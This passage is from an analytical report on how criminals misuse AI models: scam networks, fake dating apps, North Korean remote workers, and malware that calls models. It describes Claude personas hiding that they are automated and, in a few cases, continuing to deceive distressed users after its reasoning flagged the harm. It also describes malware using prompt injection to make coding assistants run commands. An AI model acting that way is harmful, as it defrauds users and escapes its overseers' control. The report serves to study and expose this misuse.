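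A Nigerian network asked the model for advice on advertising to wealthy people in Latin America and had it check draft ads against a social media platform's published rules. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places, and some of its workers asked about the penalties for running online scams.

OpenAI concluded from these cases that scammers were mostly fitting AI into existing methods to work faster and at larger scale. It also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it, a figure examined in a later section. Both findings suit a company that sells the model, but details of the cases support the first. For example, the early WhatsApp messages in Wrong Number don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models. They were routine texts that could go to every recruit, so the scammers had no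 need to generate new ones. In the Date Bait case, the scammers had to reach Indonesians before language skills could help, and OpenAI thought that targeted ads had been a key driver of engagement.

In February 2026 OpenAI also exposed "False Witness", a group that targeted people who had lost money to fraud. It posed as at least six law firms that could recover the losses. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages and to make their replies sound like an American lawyer's, but they also produced fake bar association cards and bogus confidentiality agreements, which discouraged victims from seeking other help. They said that the International Criminal Court supervised them and that they would charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, but then demanded a 15% "service fee" before they would release it.

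The network around Poipet that OpenAI described in July 2026 ran several kinds of scam at once. Some members used dating profiles to win targets' trust, then suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling platforms offering bonuses, or as police officers demanding fines for serious crimes. The network also generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share purchases.

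According to OpenAI, this network's members kept records of workers' debts, pay deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. They also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. Criminal groups in South East Asia are known to recruit people with such offers and then force them to run scams. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but some of the people using the banned accounts may have been victims of trafficking.

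### How OpenAI could tell whether anyone paid

Without payment records, OpenAI has to infer losses from what scammers paste into ChatGPT, or look for complaints elsewhere.

| Case | Evidence that victims paid |
|---|---|
| Romance baiting, February 2025 | Some chats mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars |
| Fake reviews, February 2025 | Some chats and online reports suggested that victims had paid |
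| Wrong Number, June 2025 | Recruits demanded refunds, and there were reports outside ChatGPT |
| Cambodian, Myanmar and Nigerian networks, October 2025 | OpenAI reported no losses |
| Date Bait, February 2026 | The scammers' own messages suggested income of thousands of dollars a day |
| False Witness, February 2026 | The scammers' messages suggested losses of thousands of dollars per victim, and the FBI and a law firm had issued warnings |
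| Poipet network, July 2026 | Chats mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars |

The refund demands in Wrong Number are probably the best evidence from inside ChatGPT that people paid, though they don't show how many paid or how much. OpenAI also saw apparently genuine users defending the companies on social media. That makes sense if, as public reports suggest, some of these companies used new recruits' fees to pay existing recruits just enough to keep them interested.

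A scammer's claim about income is weaker evidence. Staff may exaggerate to please a supervisor, although a group that keeps daily accounts of its victims has some reason to keep them accurate. OpenAI says at the start of its account of the Date Bait case that the group was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but under "Impact" it says only that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and that it could not verify the scammers' claims. The second statement is safer because a target is not necessarily a victim.

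The figures are at least compatible. If the group took $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average victim would have lost about $300. An average that low is easy to reconcile with a final demand of $1,200, but a demand of $12,000 is harder to explain unless few victims got that far or paid. Both inputs are only examples from within the ranges OpenAI gives, so $300 is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

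The FBI had warned the public about the False Witness scam and said that it targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. At least one law firm whose name the scammers had used also published a warning. The fraud was therefore known outside OpenAI, but OpenAI could not verify the losses its users mentioned.

OpenAI also recorded failures, which are useful because criminals have less reason to invent them. Some targets of the romance baiters accused them of running a scam or told them to go away. In the fake-review case, mentors often had to ask why a target had stopped replying, and OpenAI thought the scam probably had a low success rate. Such a scam can still be profitable if each attempt costs very little, and cheap translation and automatic replies may matter most because they lower that cost.

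### Services that fraudsters sell to one another

Some criminals sell tools to scammers instead of running scams themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on fraud services involving stolen payment cards and false identities. It also reported on a Telegram bot that romance scammers used to write their messages on dating apps.

Losses from a service like this are even harder to trace than losses from a scam. The operator deals with paying scammers, who copy the messages into conversations on other platforms, so the model provider is a further step removed from the people who receive them. The provider can learn that criminals want such a tool, and perhaps how much they use it, but the bot's existence doesn't establish that any particular recipient lost money.

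### GTG-15001: dating apps with Claude as the date

Anthropic calls GTG-15001 a "cousin" of the Telegram bot, but it was a much larger business and dealt with its targets directly. A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, mainly for users in the United States, and to run most of the profiles on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people.

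About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw belonged to Claude personas, and the rest belonged to human gig workers the studio had recruited by invitation. Users could not tell which were which. Anthropic does not say how many workers there were, but if the same ratio held for everyone active in those two weeks, there would have been roughly 1,600.

The workers' main job was to make the apps seem genuine by appearing on live video calls and following users back on social media. For some messages, a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one, which stopped Claude from sending an automatic reply to the same user. The studio paid workers for each message, call and follow, and let them withdraw their earnings once these passed a low threshold.

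Claude ran the studio's personas without a worker approving each reply. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Other software generated fake "likes" and profile visitors, could play a recorded "video" when no worker was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. A separate image model produced the profile pictures.

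The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. Since there were at least 25,000 people, that averages at most about 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the total includes the users' own messages. If it does, Claude may have written only about half of them.

The operation's 2.36 million messages in 14 days come to almost 170,000 a day, or about two every second around the clock. A person sending one message a minute for an eight-hour shift would send 480 a day, so the studio would have needed about 350 such people every day to match the total. Each persona averaged about 36 messages a day, which a human could easily manage, but the studio saved labor by running thousands of personas at once. These figures don't show whether Claude is also better than a person at winning someone's trust. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at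 Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment on that question, which a later section covers.

The apps made money by selling coins, which users needed to keep matching and messaging once they had used up an allowance. Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent in total, but two told reporters they had paid. In CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’*, Max Aurel, a logistics worker from Chicago, says a woman video-called him less than a minute after he joined the app Romi. The call ended after two minutes, and the app prompted him to buy credits to continue. He spent $2 and deleted the app the same day.

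The other user, a construction worker from Texas, told CNA that $10 bought 500 coins, enough for about ten minutes of texting. He then subscribed for $40 a month, which gave him 2,000 coins at the same price per coin. When he asked his matches for a date or a video call, they all said they preferred to stay on the app. He cancelled after a week. CNA could not establish which of the two men's conversations were with AI, but their accounts confirm that people paid to use one of the apps Anthropic had named.

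The Verge, a technology news site, asked the security researcher Matthew Gore-Kormanik to examine the apps. He found that several supposedly separate ones shared code and servers, according to Digital Trends' *Looking for love?*. This supports Anthropic's claim that a single operation was behind them. NDTV's *Dating App Scams Use Gig Workers, AI Chatbots To Deceive Thousands* adds that a match called Jennifer made a video call to him that showed only a moving curtain. She later complimented his voice, although his microphone had been off.

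Observers disagree about what to call the business because these payments were small. Ma Rui, a technology analyst, told CNA that the apps were mainly meant to keep people chatting, unlike a scam that takes $20,000 from someone's retirement savings. Brian Hanley of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance was more troubled that deception was part of the product. Hanley's point is stronger. The amount each person lost affects how serious the fraud was, but the studio still made a false claim. Although people can reasonably pay to chat with an AI character, these users paid because the studio had told them the characters were human.

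Courts in China have treated similar conduct without AI as fraud. In July 2025 a court in Henan province jailed a chat worker for one year and three months who had used a false name, age and marital status on a dating app and hinted at marriage to keep one man paying. The man spent 39,327 yuan, about $5,500, far more than either of the men CNA interviewed. It is unclear from Anthropic's figures whether anyone on GTG-15001's apps spent that much.

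The studio bought its access to Claude through Chinese resellers, who let it switch between accounts and get around Anthropic's ban on use from China. Anthropic closed the accounts it had linked to the studio, including some held by the studio's employees, and told the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It also gave details to Apple and Google, because the apps could hide some features during app store review. Closing the accounts could cut the apps off from Claude, but it couldn't remove them from people's phones. Digital Trends reports that several apps stayed available for months after Anthropic discovered the network. One of them, Kira, was still on Google Play on 17 September, a week after Anthropic published its report.

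### Why one conversation rarely gives a scam away

Claude stayed in character in "effectively all" of the GTG-15001 exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic does not say how many it sampled or how it chose them.

Anthropic says that the studio's system prompt, the instructions it wrote for Claude to receive with each conversation, looked like one for an ordinary roleplay or companion app. Many people use such apps knowing that a machine writes the replies, and they would be annoyed if the character kept dropping the role. A flirtatious message is harmless on an app like that, but it is part of a fraud if the recipient has paid to meet a real woman. The studio made its false claim in its advertising and took payments through the coin system, and neither was visible in the conversation.

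This explains much of what happened, but not all of it. The instructions told the personas to conceal that they were automated. That rule could belong to an innocent roleplay app, so it is weak evidence by itself. Users' messages sometimes supply the missing evidence. For example, the Texan's request for a date "if you're a real person" strongly suggests that the sender doesn't know what is writing the replies. Such a message could be a reason for a model to break character, even without information about the app's advertising.

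In a small number of the sampled exchanges, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in persona. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Better information about the business would have helped in most conversations, but continuing after identifying the harm, as Claude did in these few, is a failure of its training or safeguards.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with translation, because a request to translate "I missed you today", a remark about golf or even investment advice can be innocent. A longer conversation reveals more once the affection turns into requests for money. In several of OpenAI's cases, though, the clearest evidence came from the scammers' other requests. The Date Bait group asked for reports on how much it could take in each "kill", and one suspected member of the network gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking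 for tax advice.

Other leads came from outside the model. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, tipped off OpenAI about the fake-review group in 2025. In two cases, the scammers texted an OpenAI investigator. In the golf case, OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which then traced related activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia.

NDTV reports that Anthropic discovered GTG-15001 after noticing that one account was sending an unusually large number of requests each day. If so, the volume of requests exposed the business before the content of its messages did. A provider can notice hundreds of thousands of daily requests without reading any of them. A scammer who translates by hand for a few dozen targets doesn't cause such a spike, and each request may look like one from somebody in a long-distance relationship.

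## North Korean remote workers

North Korean remote workers use false identities to get jobs, mostly in software. Their employers do get some work, but the wages go to a government under heavy international sanctions. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have all reported on the scheme. Prosecutors and several governments have too, so the companies' claims are easier to check than in most other cases.

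### From a false name to a wage

Microsoft tracks the workers under the name Jasper Sleet and described their usual methods in June 2025. A worker steals an identity, or rents one from someone who knows how it will be used. The worker then creates an email address, a LinkedIn profile and code samples to match the identity, and applies for remote jobs. Many applications go through staffing companies, which Microsoft considers the easiest route to a job.

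After hiring the worker, the employer sends a laptop to the worker's supposed home. A paid helper receives it and keeps it running. Investigators call these helpers facilitators, and they call a home where the laptops are kept a "laptop farm". The worker controls the laptop from abroad, but the employer sees a connection from the country where the worker claims to live.

The wages often go to the bank account of a helper, who keeps a share and sends the rest abroad. According to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States and ten allies issued on 31 July, the workers pass their earnings to the North Korean agencies they belong to. Many live in North Korea, China or Russia, and others live in South East Asia and Africa. They have reason to hide their nationality, because a UN resolution requires member states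 to send home most North Koreans who earn money on their territory.

The helpers do more than plug in laptops. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes an October 2026 FBI notice on the services that North Koreans buy from Americans, which include appearing on camera, attending interviews, and giving fingerprints or urine samples for an employer's checks. The FBI says the North Koreans look for people under financial stress and often claim to be Chinese, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine.

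Some workers also steal from their employers. WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), written for water utilities, quotes an earlier FBI warning that workers, once discovered, held stolen data and code for ransom. Some published the code. By October 2026 the FBI had also seen workers threaten violence and hire Americans to intimidate companies in person. This is data extortion like that described earlier, except that the employer had given the worker access.

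### What prosecutors and governments have established

American prosecutors have mostly convicted the workers' helpers. The table's details on the Wangs come from Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026), those on Prince and Knoot from its *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (2026), those on Didenko from the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, and those on Bostelle and Pena from Greig.

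| Defendants | Outcome | Employers deceived | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 108 and 92 months in prison | More than 100 | More than $5 million for North Korea |
| Erick Prince | 18 months | Nearly 70 together with Knoot's case | More than $943,000 in salaries |
| Matthew Knoot | 18 months | At least 4 | More than $250,000 |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 60 months | 40 | He agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million |
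| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | Charged in October 2026 | About 70 | More than $3 million |

Employers lose more than the wages they pay these workers. Knoot's victims spent over $500,000 on audits and repairs, twice what the scheme had earned from them. The Wangs' victims reported at least $3 million in legal and other costs. In that case, someone abroad also spent several weeks in a defence contractor's systems and obtained export-controlled technical data.

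The Wangs and their partners used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, and Didenko managed as many as 871 false or stolen identities, according to the Justice Department. In September 2026, investigators raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

The sums cited in court probably understate the total. Microsoft cites a January 2025 indictment in which prosecutors traced at least $866,255 to ten of at least 64 deceived companies. If those ten were typical, the total would be about $5.5 million, but this estimate may be too high because prosecutors may have found larger sums easier to trace.

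The US Treasury's estimate of the scheme's revenue is far larger, at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year. The cases of the Wangs, Prince and Knoot, and Bostelle and Pena add up to a little over $9 million across about seven years, so they can't confirm an estimate of this size.

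A rough calculation suggests the estimates are at least believable. American prosecutors have said that some workers could earn more than $300,000 a year, according to the news site The Record. Earning $800 million would take about 2,700 workers at $300,000 each, or 8,000 at $100,000 each. Prosecutors and Microsoft both refer to "thousands" of workers, which fits either number.

North Korea rejects the accusations. RTHK (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the July alert a political accusation meant to justify pressure on sovereign states. The alert comes from North Korea's adversaries, but the Wangs, Prince and Didenko pleaded guilty to their parts in the scheme, and employers suffered losses.

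These sources contain much less information about AI. Prosecutors did not need to establish whether a person or an AI wrote the code, because wire fraud and identity theft are crimes either way. The people they convicted had hosted laptops, moved money or supplied identities, and were unlikely to know.

Governments mention AI mainly as a means of disguise. In August 2025 the United States, Japan and South Korea said that many workers relied on AI tools and foreign helpers to conceal their identities, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The July 2026 alert lists awkward machine translation as a warning sign, but cautions that language models can now produce convincing profiles and messages. It gives no evidence for its remarks on AI, and some of its information may come from the AI companies, since OpenAI passed its findings to the authorities.

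Microsoft reports that, according to the US government, more than 300 American companies unknowingly employed North Korean remote workers between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so North Korea was already running the scheme on a large scale without it. AI did not make the scheme possible, but it may since have made it cheaper, larger or accessible to less skilled workers.

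### What each company could see

The companies watched different parts of the scheme.

| Account | Application | Interview | Daily work | Misuse of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | CVs, cover letters, invented referees | Answers to questions | Code, messages, cover stories | None reported |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Automated CVs, recruitment of helpers | Answers and coding assignments | Help with setting up remote laptops | None reported |
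| Microsoft, June 2025 | Altered photos, CVs, false profiles | Trials of voice-changing software | Sign-ins and remote-access tools | Theft and extortion |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | False careers, tailored CVs | Practice and live help with coding tests | Programming and emails | None reported |
| Microsoft, March 2026 | Names, summaries of job adverts | Voice-changing software in use | Replies to colleagues, pieces of code | Described mainly for attackers in general |
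| Microsoft, April 2026 | Visits to recruitment sites | Advice on what to look for | Payroll changes, suspicious sign-ins | Advice on what to look for |

Of the developers, OpenAI saw the most complete sequence, from job applications to apparent employment. In February 2025 it reported that users had written applications with ChatGPT and then invented people to recommend the applicant. Once they seemed to have a job, they asked ChatGPT for help with code and for excuses for avoiding video calls, working strange hours or logging in from the wrong country. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts, but acknowledged that it could see only a small part of the activity.

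Four months later, OpenAI described what seemed to be two groups of users. A core group had automated the writing of CVs and looked into software for tracking applications. Others, probably contractors, filled in applications and asked the core group about their own pay. Some of the contractors seemed to be in Africa. The core group also asked for programs that move the mouse or keep a computer awake, presumably so that a laptop in someone's home would appear to be in use.

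In October 2024 Microsoft found a public online folder containing the workers' CVs, photographs and email accounts, along with guides to identity theft. The workers had used an AI tool to put their faces into stolen documents and to make their portraits look more professional. Unlike a chat log, the folder also held records of the business around the AI use, including a spreadsheet of work done and payments received. Microsoft does not say how many workers the folder covered.

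Microsoft's April 2026 study used records from Workday, which many companies use for hiring and payroll. Microsoft saw several accounts, connecting from systems it had already tied to Jasper Sleet, go through recruitment sites in the same repeated pattern, though any one application looked innocent. After a hire, somebody using those systems would sign in as the new employee and enter bank details for the wages. New hires also triggered frequent "impossible travel" alerts in their first months, which mean that one account has signed in from two places too far apart for the time between.

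None of these records can show whether AI wrote an application. Microsoft refers readers to its March study for the workers' use of AI. That study covers Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, a North Korean group whose malware a later section discusses. It reports that Jasper Sleet asked AI services for names and email formats to suit a nationality, and for the skills that employers wanted. It does not say which services or how Microsoft saw the requests.

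The accounts agree most closely about job applications. OpenAI and Anthropic saw the requests made to their models, and Microsoft saw the finished photographs and CVs. OpenAI and Anthropic also independently recorded the workers using models for code and workplace messages in their daily work. The accounts agree less about theft. Microsoft and the FBI report it, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe these workers using a model to steal from an employer. These accounts are compatible, since an employee with access can copy a company's code without AI.

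But the companies did not all identify the workers independently. OpenAI could not determine its users' location or nationality. It connected them with North Korea because they behaved like the workers Microsoft and Google had publicly described. Anthropic found its accounts through public reporting, then found more through private exchanges with other investigators. If Microsoft or Google had wrongly included some ordinary fraudsters in its description, OpenAI and Anthropic could have repeated the mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. The requests themselves are better evidence because the companies recorded them directly.

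In June 2025 Microsoft had not seen North Korean workers combine AI-generated voice and video, but thought that doing so could free them from paying people to stand in for them at interviews. OpenAI had also seen no use of its speech tools. In March 2026 Microsoft listed live voice changing and false video among attackers' techniques. The FBI still described North Koreans paying Americans to stand in for them in October 2026, so the technology had not replaced all the stand-ins, though it may have replaced some.

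### Could they do the job without AI?

Anthropic made a much stronger claim in August 2025, saying that the workers' most striking feature was their "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles". They did not seem able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed interviews and satisfied their employers.

Anthropic points out that North Korea used to train its remote workers for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could send out. If AI can replace that training, North Korea can send out far more.

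Anthropic gave this breakdown of how the workers used Claude:

| Use | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the parts of websites and apps that users see | 61% |
| General programming and scripts | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Programming for servers and databases | 3% |

Programming makes up 90% of this activity. Anthropic also says about 80% of the workers' use was consistent with active employment. If both figures refer to the same activity, about a tenth of it was programming for some other purpose, perhaps coding tests or portfolio samples. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts or say whether it counted requests, conversations or something else.

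The breakdown is good evidence that these people used Claude at work. It doesn't show that they couldn't work without it, because a competent web developer who used Claude every day might produce much the same percentages. It also has no category for workplace messages, so it doesn't support the claim that the workers couldn't communicate on their own.

The examples are more suggestive. They include users asking how to check whether a programming language was installed, what a standard database address meant, how to use Outlook, and what an emoticon and a colleague's remark about a picnic meant. But the examples are "simulated", like the documents in the GTG-2002 case, so the wording may not be the users' own.

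Even if real users sent very similar requests, those requests would be evidence of different things. A professional programmer would normally recognise a database address, though someone who only designs web pages might not. A person who grew up in North Korea could be an excellent programmer and never have opened Outlook. Trouble with an emoticon is evidence of the person's level of English or experience of Western offices, not their ability to code. Another example is about setting up two complicated server systems to work together, which experienced engineers also look up.

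Chat logs also give a biased picture of ability, because people ask for help with what they don't know. Anthropic did not see what the workers did without Claude. To judge their ability, it would need to compare them with ordinary programmers in similar jobs, and it published no such comparison. Their requests for code may well look as ordinary as the requests for help with emails that Microsoft described.

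Anthropic's wording also becomes firmer. Its summary refers to "apparent dependency" and people who "appear unable" to do basic tasks, but it later says that they "cannot" build simple parts of a website without step-by-step guidance. It presents no test in between that would justify dropping "appear". Its claim that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting, so the people in those jobs may not be the ones who sent Claude the most basic questions.

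Other investigators describe the workers differently. Two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft called them "highly skilled" and said that some employers had counted them among their most talented staff. The eleven governments wrote in the July 2026 alert that the workers "often possess high-level skills". These descriptions are evidence against the idea that AI had replaced skilled workers across the scheme. They are weaker evidence about any individual worker, because an employer who praises an employee's code can't always tell how much of it a model wrote. The governments' wording also allows for many workers having few skills.

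The FBI's October 2026 notice suggests another explanation. North Koreans who get a job increasingly pay a freelancer a fraction of the salary to do the work. The freelancers are usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country. An employee who can't program could therefore keep the job without relying on AI. This also makes Anthropic's records harder to interpret, since the user who needed help with a basic task may have been a freelancer rather than a North Korean. OpenAI had noticed probable contractors in June 2025, but as far as it could tell, they were applying for jobs and not yet doing the work.

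It would also be a little odd for North Koreans to pay freelancers to do these jobs if Claude could do everything the jobs required. Even then, they might want someone to attend meetings or check the model's work, and a person with several jobs has limited time. But the payments suggest that human labour was still worth paying for more than a year after Anthropic said AI had "effectively removed" the need for training.

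The scheme most likely employs people of very different abilities. Some are good programmers who use AI to save time and hide their poor English, while others may depend on it. Anthropic has shown that this second group plausibly exists, but not how large it is or that its members would fail without AI.

If the workers depended on Claude as completely as Anthropic says, their work should have suffered as soon as Anthropic banned their accounts, unless they had another model ready. Anthropic does not report what happened to their jobs.

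## Malware written with AI or calling on AI

Malware is software written to harm the people whose devices it runs on, for example by stealing their passwords or encrypting their files. Criminals can have a language model write code for malware, in which case the finished program runs without the model. They can also build malware that sends requests to a model while running and acts on the answers.

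The companies learn about malware from account logs and from samples, copies of programs that analysts have found. Logs show that someone asked for code, and often how well they understood it, but rarely whether they used it. A sample shows that the code exists and what it is designed to do, but rarely who wrote it or whether it worked on a victim. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly have logs. Google also owns VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have dozens of antivirus programs check it.

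### Malware developers in the account logs

OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a case it called "ScopeCreep", in which a Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware. The developer opened accounts with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement, and abandoned it. The finished program posed as a tool that adds a crosshair to video games. It stole passwords and other login data from browsers and notified the developer on Telegram when it infected a new device.

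OpenAI could trace this malware beyond ChatGPT because the developer had put the fake tool in a public code repository and samples had turned up on VirusTotal. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably reached real users, but it saw no sign of wide distribution. The developer's motive was probably money, since stolen passwords are easy to sell, but the logs are not enough to confirm this.

In the October 2025 case, Russian-speaking users were developing a program for controlling other people's computers, a password stealer and ways to hide both from security software. OpenAI tied them to criminal groups through their Telegram posts. Some of their requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for chores such as generating passwords in bulk. They kept returning to the same code, which suggests steady development. OpenAI says its models refused openly malicious requests.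 The models did supply other code, much of which also has ordinary uses. OpenAI named no victims. The Telegram posts show that the users wanted other criminals to see their work, but they don't establish that anyone used the tools.

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes someone in Britain, tracked as GTG-5004, who sold malware to other criminals. This person had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware program alone cost $400, a kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic did not report how many customers the seller had, or any attack in which a customer used the ransomware.

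Anthropic judged that the seller seemed unable to build working ransomware without Claude, particularly the encryption and the parts that evade security software. The evidence has the same weakness as for the North Korean workers, since chat logs mostly record what people need help with. The seller could also have adapted the source code that leaked in 2021 from Babuk, an older ransomware program, instead of using Claude. Adapting existing code takes less skill than writing it.

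The ScopeCreep developers described by OpenAI seem to have known Windows well and used ChatGPT to work faster, so they would probably have produced something similar without it. GTG-5004 may have gained much more from AI. But the evidence of harm is stronger for ScopeCreep, because samples were circulating, whereas Anthropic reported only that GTG-5004's ransomware was for sale.

A provider can learn more from its logs when someone pastes existing malware into a conversation. In November 2025 Google reported that an Iranian state group had asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign. A provider could in principle use such details to match a criminal's conversation to malware from a victim's computer, but the companies rarely report doing so.

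### Programs that call a model while they run

Antivirus programs have traditionally recognised malware by fragments of code that it shares with earlier copies. Criminals were scrambling their code automatically to avoid this long before language models existed. A program that gets code from a model while running takes this evasion further, because part of its code is missing from the file that analysts examine and may differ each time. But the program needs an internet connection and usually an API key, which the provider can cancel, and nobody checks the model's answer before the program acts on it.

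Google announced the first such programs it had found in November 2025, and described others in February and May 2026.

| Program | What it used a model for | Experimental or used in attacks | Was the motive money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code | Experimental | Probably, judging by file names |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for collecting documents | Used in attacks | No, Russian state hackers used it |
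| QUIETVAULT | Searching an infected computer for more secrets | Used in attacks | Google's summary gives no motive |
| HONESTCUE | Code that fetches and runs further malware | Probably experimental | Unknown |
| PROMPTSPY | Operating an Android phone | Google described no victims | Unknown |

PROMPTFLUX was malware disguised as an installer. Its "Thinking Robot" component prompted Gemini for code that would evade antivirus software, and one version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. But the developer had disabled the function for updating the program with Gemini's code, and Google found that the malware couldn't yet compromise a device or network. Google did not link it to any known group, but inferred a financial motive because the file names imitated ordinary software that might appeal to almost anyone, whereas spies tend to choose lures for particular targets. This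 inference is reasonable, but someone who was only experimenting might also choose a generic name.

Google first saw a live attack with a program of this kind in June 2025, when APT28, the Russian military hackers, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. It prompted a model for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents, then ran whatever the model returned. The program could have included such commands from the start, so the model gave it no obvious new ability.

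The HONESTCUE malware sent Gemini a request for a short program that would download and run other malware. It ran the resulting code in memory so that it left no file on the disk. Google pointed out in February 2026 that the request was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know its purpose. Model developers face much the same problem with the dating apps, whose system prompt resembled one for an innocent roleplay service.

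Google thought HONESTCUE was probably the work of one person or a small group with modest skills. A single VirusTotal user had uploaded many samples, each slightly different from the last, perhaps to test whether antivirus programs would catch them. The developer also used the chat service Discord to test delivery of the malware. A criminal preparing an attack, a student or a security researcher might do all this.

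PROMPTSPY, which the security firm ESET discovered, shows more clearly what a model can add to malware. It sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returned instructions on where to tap or swipe. Phone layouts differ, so fixed instructions that work on one phone may fail on another. ESET's early findings described one use of this ability, keeping the malicious app running. Google later found that the malware's developers had designed the component to accept other goals. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the malware and found no apps containing it in its Play store.

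Some malware uses AI tools that the victim has already installed. QUIETVAULT stole programmers' access tokens, then used AI tools on the infected computer to look for other secrets. DUSTMAKER, which Google described in September 2026, targets coding assistants. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, DUSTMAKER makes an assistant run commands in the background through prompt injection, text that a model mistakes for legitimate instructions. The attacker doesn't need an API key for this, and to the model's provider the activity may look like a paying customer's ordinary use of the assistant.

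The evidence of a financial motive is stronger for DUSTMAKER than for any program in the table. The group behind it, UNC6780 or TeamPCP, sells stolen logins for AI tools to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Google reported in May that the group made money from earlier thefts by working with ransomware and extortion gangs, and that Mandiant had handled numerous break-ins linked to those thefts. Mandiant's cases confirm that the group had victims, but they involved an earlier password stealer, so they don't show how well DUSTMAKER's use of AI works. The group has also published malware of its own, so later copies may come from other people.

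Malware that changes its own code still has to do recognisable things, such as read stored passwords or encrypt thousands of files. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, a review for the security company Palo Alto Networks, McBroom (2026) argues that existing tools that look for suspicious behaviour can stop AI-written code. Palo Alto Networks sells such tools and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for malware that uses a model mainly to disguise familiar behaviour.

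### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

In August 2025 ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. While running, the program had a language model write small scripts that could search a computer's files, copy them to the attacker and encrypt them, on both Windows and Linux. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal and had not seen it used in an attack.

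Researchers at New York University's engineering school had written the program to show that such ransomware was possible, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* names the doctoral candidate Md Raz as lead author of their paper and says that ESET at first mistook the prototype for an active threat.

ESET correctly saw that PromptLock called a model and had the functions of ransomware, but it was mistaken about who had made the program and why. It could not have determined this from the code, because a criminal's unfinished ransomware might look exactly the same. The upload to VirusTotal didn't help, since criminals, victims and researchers all use the site.

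Google included PromptLock in its November 2025 report, about two months after the program's origin became public. It labelled the program "experimental" and noted that somebody had identified it as a proof of concept. Both statements are accurate, but the entry doesn't mention that the program came from a university. The entry is in a table of malware that Google "detected in 2025", under a heading about threat actors developing new AI capabilities. A reader who didn't know the program's origin would probably assume that a criminal wrote it.

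Google opened its report by announcing that adversaries were now "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", and listed five programs in a table. At most one of them is an example of profit-seeking criminals using malware that calls an AI model. PromptLock was an academic project, and PROMPTFLUX didn't yet work. FRUITSHELL appeared in real operations but didn't call a model. It only contained text meant to confuse security software that uses AI. PROMPTSTEAL did call a model, but it served a state. Criminals may have used the fifth program, QUIETVAULT, for profit, but Google didn't identify who was behind it in the table.

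NYU Tandon then wrote that Google's findings "confirm that attackers are now creating similar malware". PROMPTSTEAL is independent support for this, because Google saw it in use two months before ESET's announcement. But it stole documents and encrypted nothing, so it didn't show that criminals had taken up AI-driven ransomware. ESET, Google and the university also all described the same prototype, PromptLock, which readers could mistake for three separate discoveries. Better evidence of criminal use came in 2026, with the JADEPUFFER extortion attack that Sysdig analysed.

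### How analysts judge whether a model wrote the code

Analysts can tell from a program's code whether it calls a model. It's harder to tell whether a model wrote the program, so they look for patterns common in machine-written code.

| Sign | Example | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leftovers from an AI coding service | COINBAIT, a fake cryptocurrency site, contained parts from the service Lovable | A person may have written much of the rest |
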